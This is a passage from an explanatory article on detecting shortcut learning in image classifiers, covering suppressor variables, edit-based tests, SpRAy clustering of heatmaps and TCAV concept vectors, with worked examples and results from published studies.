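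Whether this is an error depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label. The sky patch influences the decision but has no statistical relation to the label. A heatmap that highlights it is correct about the model, but it would be wrong to infer that the patch predicts "horse" or "car". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly traces attribution failures in general to questions that a method was not designed to answer.

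The distinction matters when deciding what to repair. Removing a shortcut can make a classifier more reliable, but removing the sky patch would make this one worse. A car with glare of 3 would then score −1 + 3 = 2, and the classifier would call it a horse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the same point about protected attributes such as sex, which a model may use only to remove their effect from other measurements.

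One remedy is to measure how each feature varies with the model's output over the whole dataset. In the example, the covariance with $f$ is 1 for the shape and 0 for the sky patch. Wilming and colleagues find that this approach, known as the pattern method, gives the suppressor no importance in their general case either. For a visible feature such as a watermark, one can count how often it appears in each class. But checking features one at a time can miss those that are uninformative separately and informative together, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains. This happens, for example, if the label depends only on whether two features agree.

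### Shortcuts without a location

A heatmap scores each part of an image, so it can't isolate a shortcut that is spread across the whole image, such as a colour cast, an overall texture or the slight darkening produced by one hospital's scanner. Even when such a property is confined to one region, highlighting that region doesn't show whether the classifier responded to its shape, colour or texture. Clark and colleagues could measure attribution to lightness only because they had given it its own channel, which someone who didn't suspect lightness would have no reason to do.

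Adebayo and colleagues tested this problem in 2022, using the tag, a pattern of stripes and background blur as shortcuts. When the researchers knew the shortcut, the attribution methods could highlight the tag and the stripes in classifiers that relied on them. None of the methods reliably showed when a classifier used the blur.

They also asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before, and only some learned in advance about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. Others saw scores for named concepts, from a method called TCAV, or the training examples that had most influenced a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

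| Explanation shown | Not warned, sound classifier | Not warned, shortcut classifier | Warned, sound classifier | Warned, shortcut classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps seem to have made unwarned participants more cautious, since their median rating of the shortcut classifier was 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led these participants to reject the classifier conclusively. Among warned participants, only the group shown concept scores rejected it. Concept scores require someone to name the concept beforehand, so they can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

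*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. But people can miss a trace of the shortcut in an explanation, so the results of the user study still matter for anyone who plans to inspect heatmaps by eye.

### Edit the suspected feature, and edit something else

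Most of these problems have the same remedy, which is to change the suspected feature and observe the classifier's answers. Adebayo and colleagues did this to establish which of their classifiers relied on a shortcut. For a tag that goes with "horse", their measure would be

$$S = P\big(\text{answer with tag is "horse"} \mid \text{answer without tag is not "horse"}\big)$$

They counted a classifier as relying on the shortcut if this share was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class they tested.

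The test also needs a control, because any unfamiliar mark might change the classifier's answer. The control is an edit of equal size elsewhere in the same picture, such as a patch made by shuffling the tag's pixels, which keeps its colours and overall brightness. Suppose the tag turns 180 of 200 car pictures (90%) into "horse", while the shuffled patch does so for 10 (5%). This difference is good evidence that the classifier responds to the tag itself. If the shuffled patch changed 170 answers, the classifier would be sensitive to patches in general. Pasting the real tag in another corner helps show whether its position matters.

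This test uses no heatmap, so it doesn't depend on how an attribution method treats weights or edges. It also works for shortcuts without a location, such as overall brightness. One can darken the whole picture and, since no separate region is left to alter as a control, use a change of similar size in another property, such as hue. Attacks cited in the sanity-check study show that heatmaps can also be manipulated deliberately, which is another reason to test the classifier's answers directly.

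Wilming and colleagues show that two common intervention tests, removing a feature and shuffling its values between examples, also assign importance to suppressors. In the glare example, raising the sky patch alone from 3 to 5 changes the horse's score from 1 to −1, so the edit makes the patch look like a shortcut. Real glare would raise both measurements, giving (6, 5), and leave the score at 1. The edit should therefore change the picture as the feature does in practice, and one should also check whether the feature is associated with the label in the data.

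Someone has to suspect a feature before they can edit it. A heatmap may lead them to suspect one, but a person looking at one picture at a time can easily miss a pattern that appears in only a small part of the dataset.

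## How can a whole dataset of heatmaps be searched for shortcuts?

If a classifier uses the same shortcut on many pictures, it should produce many similar heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which uses a program to sort the heatmaps of a whole class into groups. A person then looks at a few heatmaps from each group and judges whether the group reflects a good reason for the classifier's answer. The method doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature beforehand.

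### From heatmaps to a graph

SpRAy usually handles one class at a time. For "horse", it first computes a heatmap of the "horse" score for every horse photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP, but other attribution methods would also work.

The second step shrinks the heatmaps. The Fisher vector classifier accepts photographs of any size, so its heatmaps differ in size. The original method lays a 20 × 20 grid over each heatmap and adds up the scores in each cell, according to *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč and colleagues, 2019). Every heatmap becomes a list of 400 numbers. Comparing these lists takes less computation and is more stable, because a tag a few pixels further to the left will often fall into the same cell. Anders and colleagues skipped this step because their heatmaps all measured 224 × 224 pixels.

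The third step builds a graph, a set of points joined by links, in which each heatmap is a point. The program measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and links each one to its $k$ nearest neighbours. For example, two heatmaps that are both bright in the bottom-left corner are likely to be neighbours. A link has weight 1 if each heatmap is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0.5 if this holds in only one direction. For classes of 1,300 images, Anders and colleagues got the most consistent groups with $k = 10$. Smaller values broke the graph into too many fragments, and larger ones made little difference.

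### Why a small eigenvalue signals a separate cluster

A distinct strategy should appear in the graph as a group of heatmaps with many links among themselves and few to the rest. SpRAy finds such groups with the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$. Here $A$ is the table of link weights $a_{ij}$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the total link weight of each heatmap. If we give each heatmap $i$ a number $x_i$, then

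$$x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

A link adds to this sum when the heatmaps at its two ends have different numbers, and a strong link adds more than a weak one for the same difference. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is the lowest value the sum can take when the squares of the numbers add up to 1. The next eigenvalue is the lowest value for a second set of numbers at right angles to the first, and so on.

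In a set of six heatmaps, heatmaps 1, 2 and 3 are bright on the horse, and 4, 5 and 6 are bright on the tag. Every pair within a trio has a link of weight 1, and no link joins the two trios. Giving all six heatmaps the same number creates no difference across any link, so the first eigenvalue is 0, as it is for any graph. Giving 1 to the first trio and −1 to the second also creates no difference across any link, so the second eigenvalue is 0 too. Any further set of numbers has to differ within a trio, so the other four eigenvalues are above 0, and in this example they are all 3.

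Adding a link of weight 0.5 between heatmaps 3 and 4 makes the weighted sum of squared differences for the same numbers 0.5 × 2² = 2, or 0.33 after dividing by the sum of their squares, 6. Moving the values at the two ends of this link slightly closer together, to give 1, 1, 0.73, −0.73, −1, −1, lowers the result to 0.27, which is the new second eigenvalue. It is small because only one weak link connects the two trios.

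| Links between the two trios | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| One, of weight 0.5 | 0, 0.27, 3, 3, 3, 3.73 |
| All nine possible links, of weight 1 | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |

Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so analysts look for an eigengap, a sudden jump between one eigenvalue and the next. In the second row, the jump from 0.27 to 3 comes after two eigenvalues, which indicates two clusters. In the third row, the jump comes after the first eigenvalue, so the six heatmaps form a single group. SpRAy uses a normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which adjusts for some heatmaps having more links than others, but the eigenvalues have the same interpretation.

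The eigenvectors are the sets of numbers that achieve these lowest costs, and they show which heatmap belongs to which cluster. In the example, the second eigenvector is positive for one trio and negative for the other. More clusters require more eigenvectors, each of which gives every heatmap one coordinate. Anders and colleagues kept 32, so 32 coordinates replaced the 50,176 pixels of each heatmap. A standard algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, can then form the clusters.

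In the last step, programs such as t-SNE and UMAP plot the heatmaps as points in two dimensions, where similar heatmaps tend to lie close together. A person then looks at some of the photographs and heatmaps in each cluster and works out what they have in common.

### Why cluster heatmaps instead of photographs

Running the same procedure on the photographs themselves would group them by whatever fills most of the picture, such as sky or grass, whether or not the classifier uses it. Two tagged horse photographs, one from a beach and one from an indoor arena, have few pixel values in common, but if the classifier relies on the tag, both heatmaps are bright in the same corner. The classifier's outputs would not separate the strategies either, since the output is "horse" in every case.

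A search can also use the network's activations, which contain what it has computed from the picture. In a later version of their study, Anders and colleagues tested one method that searches activations for outliers. It ranks pictures by how far their activations lie from the average along the direction of greatest variation. They put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and trained a network on them. The method was hardly better than chance at picking out the patched aeroplanes, with an AUROC only slightly above 0.5.

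The same method worked perfectly in a second test, in which the patch appeared on 10% of all the pictures and the researchers had relabelled those pictures "aeroplane". Anders and colleagues suggest that the patch stood out there because it was often the only evidence for the label. A shortcut appears alongside the real object, so it affects the activations less conspicuously. The results are evidence against one way of searching activations, but they don't directly compare activations with heatmaps, because the researchers tested heatmap clustering on a different dataset.

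Heatmaps also depend on the photographs themselves. Clark and colleagues found that conspicuous watermarks can get high scores in the heatmaps of networks that don't rely on them. Nearly identical photographs will also usually have nearly identical heatmaps, so a tight cluster may reflect a repeated picture rather than a shortcut.

### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse heatmaps of the Fisher vector classifier. They identified four strategies:

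- a horse and rider
- a copyright tag in a portrait-format photograph
- wooden hurdles and other things that go with riding
- a copyright tag in a landscape-format photograph

The tag probably produced two clusters because the square grid squeezes tall and wide photographs differently, so the tag covers different cells. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of features a classifier uses. Researchers already knew about the tag, so the horse result mainly showed that SpRAy could recover a known shortcut without any input about its location.

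The aeroplane result was a new finding about the deep neural network, whose output had barely changed when the researchers cut out the tag. This network accepts only square images, so the software padded each photograph at the borders. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. The eigenvalues of the aeroplane heatmaps had large gaps between them, which indicated very distinct strategies, and in one cluster the network was recognising aeroplanes by the padding.

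Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. A strip of high scores along one border can easily pass for noise in a single heatmap, but it is harder to dismiss when a whole cluster has it. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly, so the padding affected its answers. The padding was added when the images were prepared for the network, so checking the original photographs for tags and watermarks would not have revealed it.

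### Searching the thousand classes of ImageNet

A person can look at the eigenvalues of every class when there are only 20. Anders and colleagues searched a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images, so they needed a way to decide which classes to inspect first. They also reconsidered how to measure the similarity of two heatmaps. Their classifier was VGG-16, a widely used network already trained on ImageNet.

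SpRAy originally used Euclidean distance, which compares two heatmaps pixel by pixel. If each heatmap has a single bright pixel of strength 1, in different places, the distance is $\sqrt{2}$ whether the pixels are one pixel apart or a hundred. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the brightness must move to turn one heatmap into the other, so a small shift counts as a small difference. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares the distances between points within one heatmap to the distances within the other, so moving, rotating or mirroring a shape makes no difference.

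Anders and colleagues tried the Gromov-Wasserstein distance and obtained clusters of similar shapes in different positions. One cluster contained the faces and heads of great grey owls, and others contained the brightly coloured necks of ring-necked snakes. But they returned to Euclidean distance because it made it much easier to tell what the members of each cluster had in common. Euclidean distance suits watermarks and borders, which usually appear in the same place in every image. It is less suited to shortcuts whose position varies, such as an object that often appears with the animal.

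To rank the classes, they scored how cleanly each one's heatmaps separate into clusters. The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction $w$ along which the clusters are furthest apart relative to their own width:

$$J(w) = \frac{w^\top S_b\, w}{w^\top S_w\, w}$$

Here $S_b$ measures the spread of the cluster centres and $S_w$ the spread of the heatmaps around their own cluster's centre. Anders and colleagues ran k-means with 2 to 30 clusters and averaged the scores. "Laptop" scored highest at 4.77, compared with 1.28 for "stethoscope", and "sliding door" scored lowest at 0.41.

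The laptop cluster consisted of computer-generated pictures of a laptop in exactly the same pose. Because the pictures do show laptops, the high score may reflect repetition in the dataset more than a wrong reason for the classifier's answer. In the later version of the study, the researchers checked the ranking by judging for themselves whether each of 103 classes contained a likely shortcut. The score predicted their judgments well among the 20 highest-scoring classes, but little better than chance among the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 chosen at random. A low score did not guarantee that a class was free of shortcuts.

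Inspecting the clusters revealed several artefacts. Some pictures of stoles had digitally rounded corners, apparently the work of one photographer, and others showed the stole on a mannequin with the same wooden head. Other artefacts included a watermark at the bottom left of garbage truck pictures, padding at the top and bottom of stethoscope pictures, and a grey border around mountain bike pictures. Several pictures in the "jigsaw puzzle" class were ordinary images with one of three digital puzzle patterns pasted on top.

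Anders and colleagues then tested some of these artefacts by editing pictures. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the probability the network gave to the artefact's class.

| Class | Artefact | Added to pictures of other classes | Removed from pictures of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole | Rounded corners | +0.04 | −18 |
| Stole | Mannequin head | +0.8 | −37 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern 1 | +1.6 | −1.5 |
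| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern 2 | +84 | −92 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern 3 | +95 | −93 |
| Mountain bike | Grey border | +0.01 | +2 |

All of these artefacts came from clusters that stood out, but their effects were very different. The grey border had almost no effect in either direction. Anders and colleagues suggest this is because other classes, such as "guillotine", contain similar borders. The rounded corners and the mannequin head contributed to the answer "stole" but could not produce it by themselves. The removal results come from only 10 pictures for the corners and 13 for the head.

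Two of the puzzle patterns had very large effects, and Anders and colleagues conclude that the network had strongly overfitted to them. But these effects are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they appear. A photograph with puzzle outlines pasted over it looks like a jigsaw puzzle, so a person might also label it as one, and removing the outlines may leave nothing in the picture that indicates a puzzle. The patterns also appeared in ImageNet's validation images, so a network that had learned only these patterns could still classify those images correctly.

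### Relevance at inner layers

LRP computes relevance at every layer, so SpRAy can also cluster the scores at an inner layer. Each score there belongs to both a region and a feature the network has computed, such as a texture. This could help with shortcuts that have no location of their own. Delzer and Bender point out that a colour cast and a background texture overlap in the pixels but may have separate features deeper in the network. But people can't read a deep layer's scores as a picture, so they have to infer the strategy from the photographs in the cluster.

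Anders and colleagues found that the best layer for separating heatmaps into clusters depends on the class. The heatmaps for "laptop" and "mountain bike" each separated most clearly at the pixels, while those for "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer. At that layer, they divided the "swimming trunks" heatmaps into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much the separability score fell when each was left out. The first two clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but aren't evidence of them. A program that flagged only the top-ranked cluster would have missed this shortcut.

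### How often the clusters match a known shortcut

ImageNet has no list of its shortcuts, so researchers who search it can't tell how many the method missed. To find out, they need data with a known shortcut. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each version, they coloured 20% of the examples of one digit and left all the other examples white. They trained a network on each version, then coloured every test image to see whether the network would mistake other digits for the one coloured in training.

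For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the network's accuracy fell from 98% or more on clean images to below 30% on coloured ones, and the heatmaps separated well into coloured and white examples. SpRAy missed the shortcut for the digit 8, where the network often classified coloured digits as 8 but the separability score was close to zero. The score was misleadingly high for the digit 1, where the colour caused comparatively little confusion. SpRAy therefore pointed to most of the shortcuts in a simple setting.

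Delzer and Bender set SpRAy a harder test, which was to label each image as having the shortcut or not. Several methods for repairing a classifier need such labels. The symmetric version of their datasets had the same proportions as the 1,000 photographs of horses and cars, with 10 exceptions to the shortcut in each class of 500. In the asymmetric version, half the images in one class had the shortcut, and the other class was split 98:2. The table gives the label accuracy for the worst and best groups.

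| Task | Shortcut | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the small square bright? | Background brightness | 82–100% | 98–100% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 20–99% | No usable labels |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 73–100%, one class only | 65–100% |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |

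In a fifth task, classifying the growth stage of ovarian follicles, follicle size was a natural shortcut. Label accuracy on this task ranged from 63% to 97%.

The accuracy in the table is the share of the images SpRAy put in a group that belonged there. The 20% is for pictures of people who weren't smiling that had a bold watermark. There were 10 of these among the 500 pictures of people not smiling. SpRAy assigned 30 pictures to this group, and 6 of them belonged. These labels are too inaccurate to use for a repair, but they are more useful as a lead, because 30 pictures chosen at random from the 500 would include fewer than one with a bold watermark on average.

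One reason for the errors is that the rare groups are small. Ten pictures of different faces may have too little in common for a pattern to show in their heatmaps. SpRAy's graph adds to the problem. If each heatmap links to its ten nearest neighbours, each member of a group of ten has only nine others to link to inside the group, so the group can't be fully separate. The tag in the horse photographs was easier to find because it appeared on about a fifth of them.

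The shortcuts also differed in kind. Only some photographs had the copyright tag, whereas every face had a watermark that varied only in opacity. Both groups could therefore have high scores in the same corner. Gender is more complex still because it shows in many features of a face. The networks in the blond task also relied on their shortcut less than those in the other symmetric tasks, so SpRAy may have had less of a distinct strategy to find.

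The choice of layer affected label quality more than any other setting Delzer and Bender tried. For background brightness, an intermediate layer separated bright from dark images better than the last layer before the output. For the other tasks, the last or second-to-last layer before the output usually worked best. They found the right layer by trial and error, looking at the resulting map each time. Clear heatmaps of faces sometimes produced poor clusters, and unclear heatmaps of squares often produced good ones, so the appearance of the heatmaps was not a reliable sign of cluster quality.

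Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering algorithms, including k-means, but almost never got usable labels. They suspect that the extreme difference in group sizes caused the failures. Only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points, occasionally did well. They obtained their labels by drawing boundaries by hand on the t-SNE and UMAP maps. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but tended to split the large group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect.

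Other artefacts sometimes determined the clusters. A few tissue images from one hospital were partly covered by a black bar, and in the symmetric dataset all of them happened to show healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped these images together instead of separating images by the two hospitals' colours. In the blond task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they wanted labels for the shortcut they had planted. The black bar could be a useful discovery for someone looking for unknown shortcuts, but nobody tested whether the network relied on it.

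Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for and could keep adjusting the settings until the clusters matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce some of their results.

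## How can one test whether a classifier relies on a named concept?

The most direct way to test for a suspected shortcut is to edit the picture, but some concepts, such as an indoor setting or a person's gender, are hard to add or remove without changing much else. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test that needs only example pictures of the concept. It finds a direction in the network's activations that represents the concept, then checks whether a small step in that direction raises the class score.

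### From example pictures to a score

A layer with 500 units turns each picture into 500 numbers, which we can treat as a point in 500-dimensional space. To locate a concept such as "striped" in this space, Kim and colleagues collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and run both through the network as far as the chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

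The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and testing it doesn't change the network's weights. A small set of pictures can be enough. A test of the class "dumbbell" used 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine and found that arms mattered more to the network's output than the other concepts tested.

The next step is to compute how fast the class score changes along the CAV. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for picture $x$, $h$ the class score that the remaining layers compute from it, and $v$ the CAV, this directional derivative is

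$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Suppose a layer has only two units and the CAV for the copyright tag is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the "horse" score is (2, −1) for one photograph, the derivative along the CAV is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more of the tag would raise the score. For another photograph, with the gradient (1, −1), the derivative is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

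The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's pictures with a positive derivative, so it is 0.8 if 80 of 100 horse photographs have one. Like the gradient heatmap, the derivative measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so the horse photographs don't need to contain the tag. Because the TCAV score counts only signs, a concept that raises the class score of every picture by a trivial amount gets a 1, as does a concept that determines the classification. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces each picture's yes-or-no value with a smooth score.

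### Could a random direction do as well?

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold because they test two hypotheses. If both sets were random, the expected score would be 0.5, because swapping the sets reverses the CAV and the sign of every picture's sensitivity to it, which makes a score of 0.8 as likely as 0.2. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures.

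In one layer of a widely used network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra", but the test rejected it. Some concepts that passed the test look like shortcuts. For example, arms often appear with dumbbells but aren't part of them, and "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

The test detects directions that change from run to run, but not an error that repeats in every run. If all the pictures of striped things were taken outdoors, every run would produce a direction that partly stands for "outdoors", which could make the scores consistent. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that as random pictures are added, the variance of the scores first falls and then often levels off. The proposed explanation is that some pictures are borderline cases, so a tiny change in the CAV can change whether they count toward the score.

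### Captions written on photographs

To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues added captions to the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions in its training data. With no wrong captions, every picture of a cab was captioned "cab", so a network could learn to read the caption instead of recognising the object. With 30% wrong captions, each picture had a 30% chance of being captioned with a random word, such as "rabbit".

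They then tested each network on photographs without captions, and took high accuracy to mean that the network had relied on the image. They also computed one CAV for the image and another for the caption, using pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, reliance varied, with accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image both rising as the share of wrong captions rose.

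Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the known answer was only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify from the image alone, but it might still rely on the caption when one is present. Testing it on an image of a cab captioned "cucumber" would check this more directly.

The researchers also asked 50 people to judge the networks from saliency maps (heatmaps). They used two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and the other with only random words. They made the maps with two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, a participant saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were, each on a 10-point scale.

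Participants correctly identified the more important concept from the maps 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the concepts or picked the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For cabs, they thought the network trained with correct captions relied more on the caption, although it relied more on the image. This fits the finding by Clark and colleagues that conspicuous watermarks get high scores whether or not a network relies on them.

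This study is good evidence against judging reliance from a few heatmaps by eye. But it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV scores, because the participants never saw any.

### A probe can find a concept that the network ignores

The linear classifier that produces a concept activation vector (CAV) is a probe, so its accuracy shows whether the layer encodes the concept, not whether the network uses it. If the gradient of the class score is at right angles to the CAV, the probe can be 100% accurate while the concept has no effect on the answer.

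In controlled tests on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used probes to recover properties with high accuracy from networks whose task didn't require them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a powerful probe can even succeed when the activations don't contain the property, by exploiting noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network.

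Unlike a probe, TCAV uses a derivative that depends on the later layers, so a concept the network doesn't use should get a low importance score. However, *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that, in practice, small changes to the example pictures can shift the scores substantially, and that a concept's score also includes the effects of correlated concepts.

TCAV scores also depend on the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. Probes for shape concepts were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested. Yet judging by the TCAV scores for the class "solid red squares", a cross had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next.

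They measured how common such conflicts were with a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if the layers split evenly. The score averaged 0.84 on Elements, where 23% of individual scores were 0.5 or lower, and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, where 14% were. A CAV-based score from a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the whole classifier relies on a concept. They recommend computing CAVs for several layers.

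### The best detector points the wrong way

Even with ideal example pictures, a linear classifier can produce the wrong direction for a concept, because it is trained to separate the two sets of pictures. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call the classifier's weights a filter and contrast it with a pattern, the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears.

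Two activations are enough to show the difference. Let $q$ be 1 if a picture has an artefact and 0 if it doesn't, and let $n$ be noise that has nothing to do with the artefact:

$$a_1 = q + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

If the noise is either 2 or −2, there are four kinds of picture:

| Artefact $q$ | Noise $n$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_1 - a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
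| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The second activation, $a_2$, is a suppressor, like the patch of sky that contained only glare. Subtracting it from $a_1$ leaves exactly $q$, so the best detector is the filter (1, −1). But adding the artefact to a picture raises $a_1$ by 1 and leaves $a_2$ unchanged, so the activations move along (1, 0).

Pahde and colleagues recover the pattern from the covariance between each activation and the artefact:

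$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_1, q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(q) + \mathrm{cov}(n, q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)} = 1, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_2, q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(n, q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)} = 0$$

The covariance of $n$ and $q$ is zero because the noise is unrelated to the artefact. When $q$ has only two values, as here, the formula simplifies to the average activation with the artefact minus the average without it. In the table, the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 0).

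Using the filter instead of the pattern can reverse the conclusion of a test. The next table shows three class scores that the later layers might compute from these activations. Its last two columns give the derivative along each direction.

| Class score | True effect of adding the artefact | Along the filter (1, −1) | Along the pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-a_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_1 + a_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
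| $a_1 + 2a_2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the first row, the filter gives every picture a positive derivative, so the TCAV score is 1 even though the classifier ignores the artefact. In the second row, the filter misses a real effect, and in the third it gives the wrong sign.

Real activations also contain noise of their own, which makes the filter less extreme but doesn't correct it. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and support vector machines, the classifiers commonly used for CAVs, favour directions with less noise. The scale of the activations also affects the result. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 makes the artefact's effect on it 1,000 times as large, but logistic regression without a penalty on large weights makes its weight 1,000 times as small.

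Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of direction, the filter and the pattern, on pictures of skin lesions with an added timestamp, hand X-rays with raised brightness, and synthetic birds. They obtained the true direction from pairs of pictures with and without the concept, by subtracting one picture's activations from the other's. The pattern was closer than the filter to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network on all three datasets. As expected, the filter was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

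In the bird data, each of ten classes depended on exactly one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, while the other parts varied at random. An accurate network had to use that part, so its TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern directions gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while filter directions gave scores closer to 0.5. For ResNet18, both kinds of direction gave perfect results.

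The difference also matters when repairing a classifier. When the researchers used the pattern to make VGG16 ignore the timestamp, its accuracy on pictures with a timestamp rose from 28% to 69%. Using a filter instead raised it to at most 37%. However, some filters did better than the pattern for ResNet18 on the X-rays. Filters are also better when the aim is only to detect whether a picture contains the concept.

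### Taking both sets from one class

The pattern removes noise that is unrelated to the concept, but it includes anything that correlates with it. Take the 1,000 photographs from the beginning, where 490 of the 500 tagged pictures showed horses and 490 of the 500 untagged ones showed cars. Suppose that a tag adds the vector $t$ to the activations, that a horse rather than a car adds $h$, and that everything else averages out. The difference between the averages is

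$$(t + 0.98\,h) - 0.02\,h = t + 0.96\,h$$

The direction for "tag" therefore points almost as much toward "horse" as toward "tag". A sound classifier whose "horse" score rises along $h$ and doesn't change along $t$ would still get a TCAV score of 1 for the tag. A linear classifier trained on the same pictures can learn a similarly mixed direction, since horse features help it predict the tag.

Delzer and Bender explain that this is why both sets should normally come from one class. With horses only, the averages are $t + h$ and $h$, and the difference is $t$. But only 10 of the horse photographs have no tag, so their average is unreliable. The two sets must also be alike in other respects. If the photographer who stamped the tags worked mainly at show-jumping events, the direction would include hurdles. Pasting the tag onto copies of the same photographs avoids both problems, if the tag is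 easy to paste.

A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues found that a CAV trained on pictures with stripes on the left represents stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. So if every example has the tag in the bottom-left corner, a low score could mean only that the classifier ignores tags in that corner. In a convolutional layer, one can check for this by arranging the CAV's entries in the layer's grid and measuring their size in each cell. Another option, which Delzer and Bender describe, is to replace each feature map with its average or maximum over all positions before computing the CAV.

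### Concepts that always occur together

Taking both sets from one class doesn't help if two concepts never appear separately. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When colours and shapes varied independently, the two concepts had no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept, so a TCAV score for "red" would also be a score for "triangle".

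Even with the weaker association, where only triangles could be red, the class "striped triangles" had a high TCAV score for red as well as for stripes and triangles, although colour was not part of its definition. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for red was misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so was unlikely to be using colour. But a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle could also have recognised them all, so a striped red square would be a better test.

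One proposed remedy is to force the directions apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties often appear together. They computed the directions for many concepts at once and added a penalty for any pair that was not at right angles:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha \,\lVert C C^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

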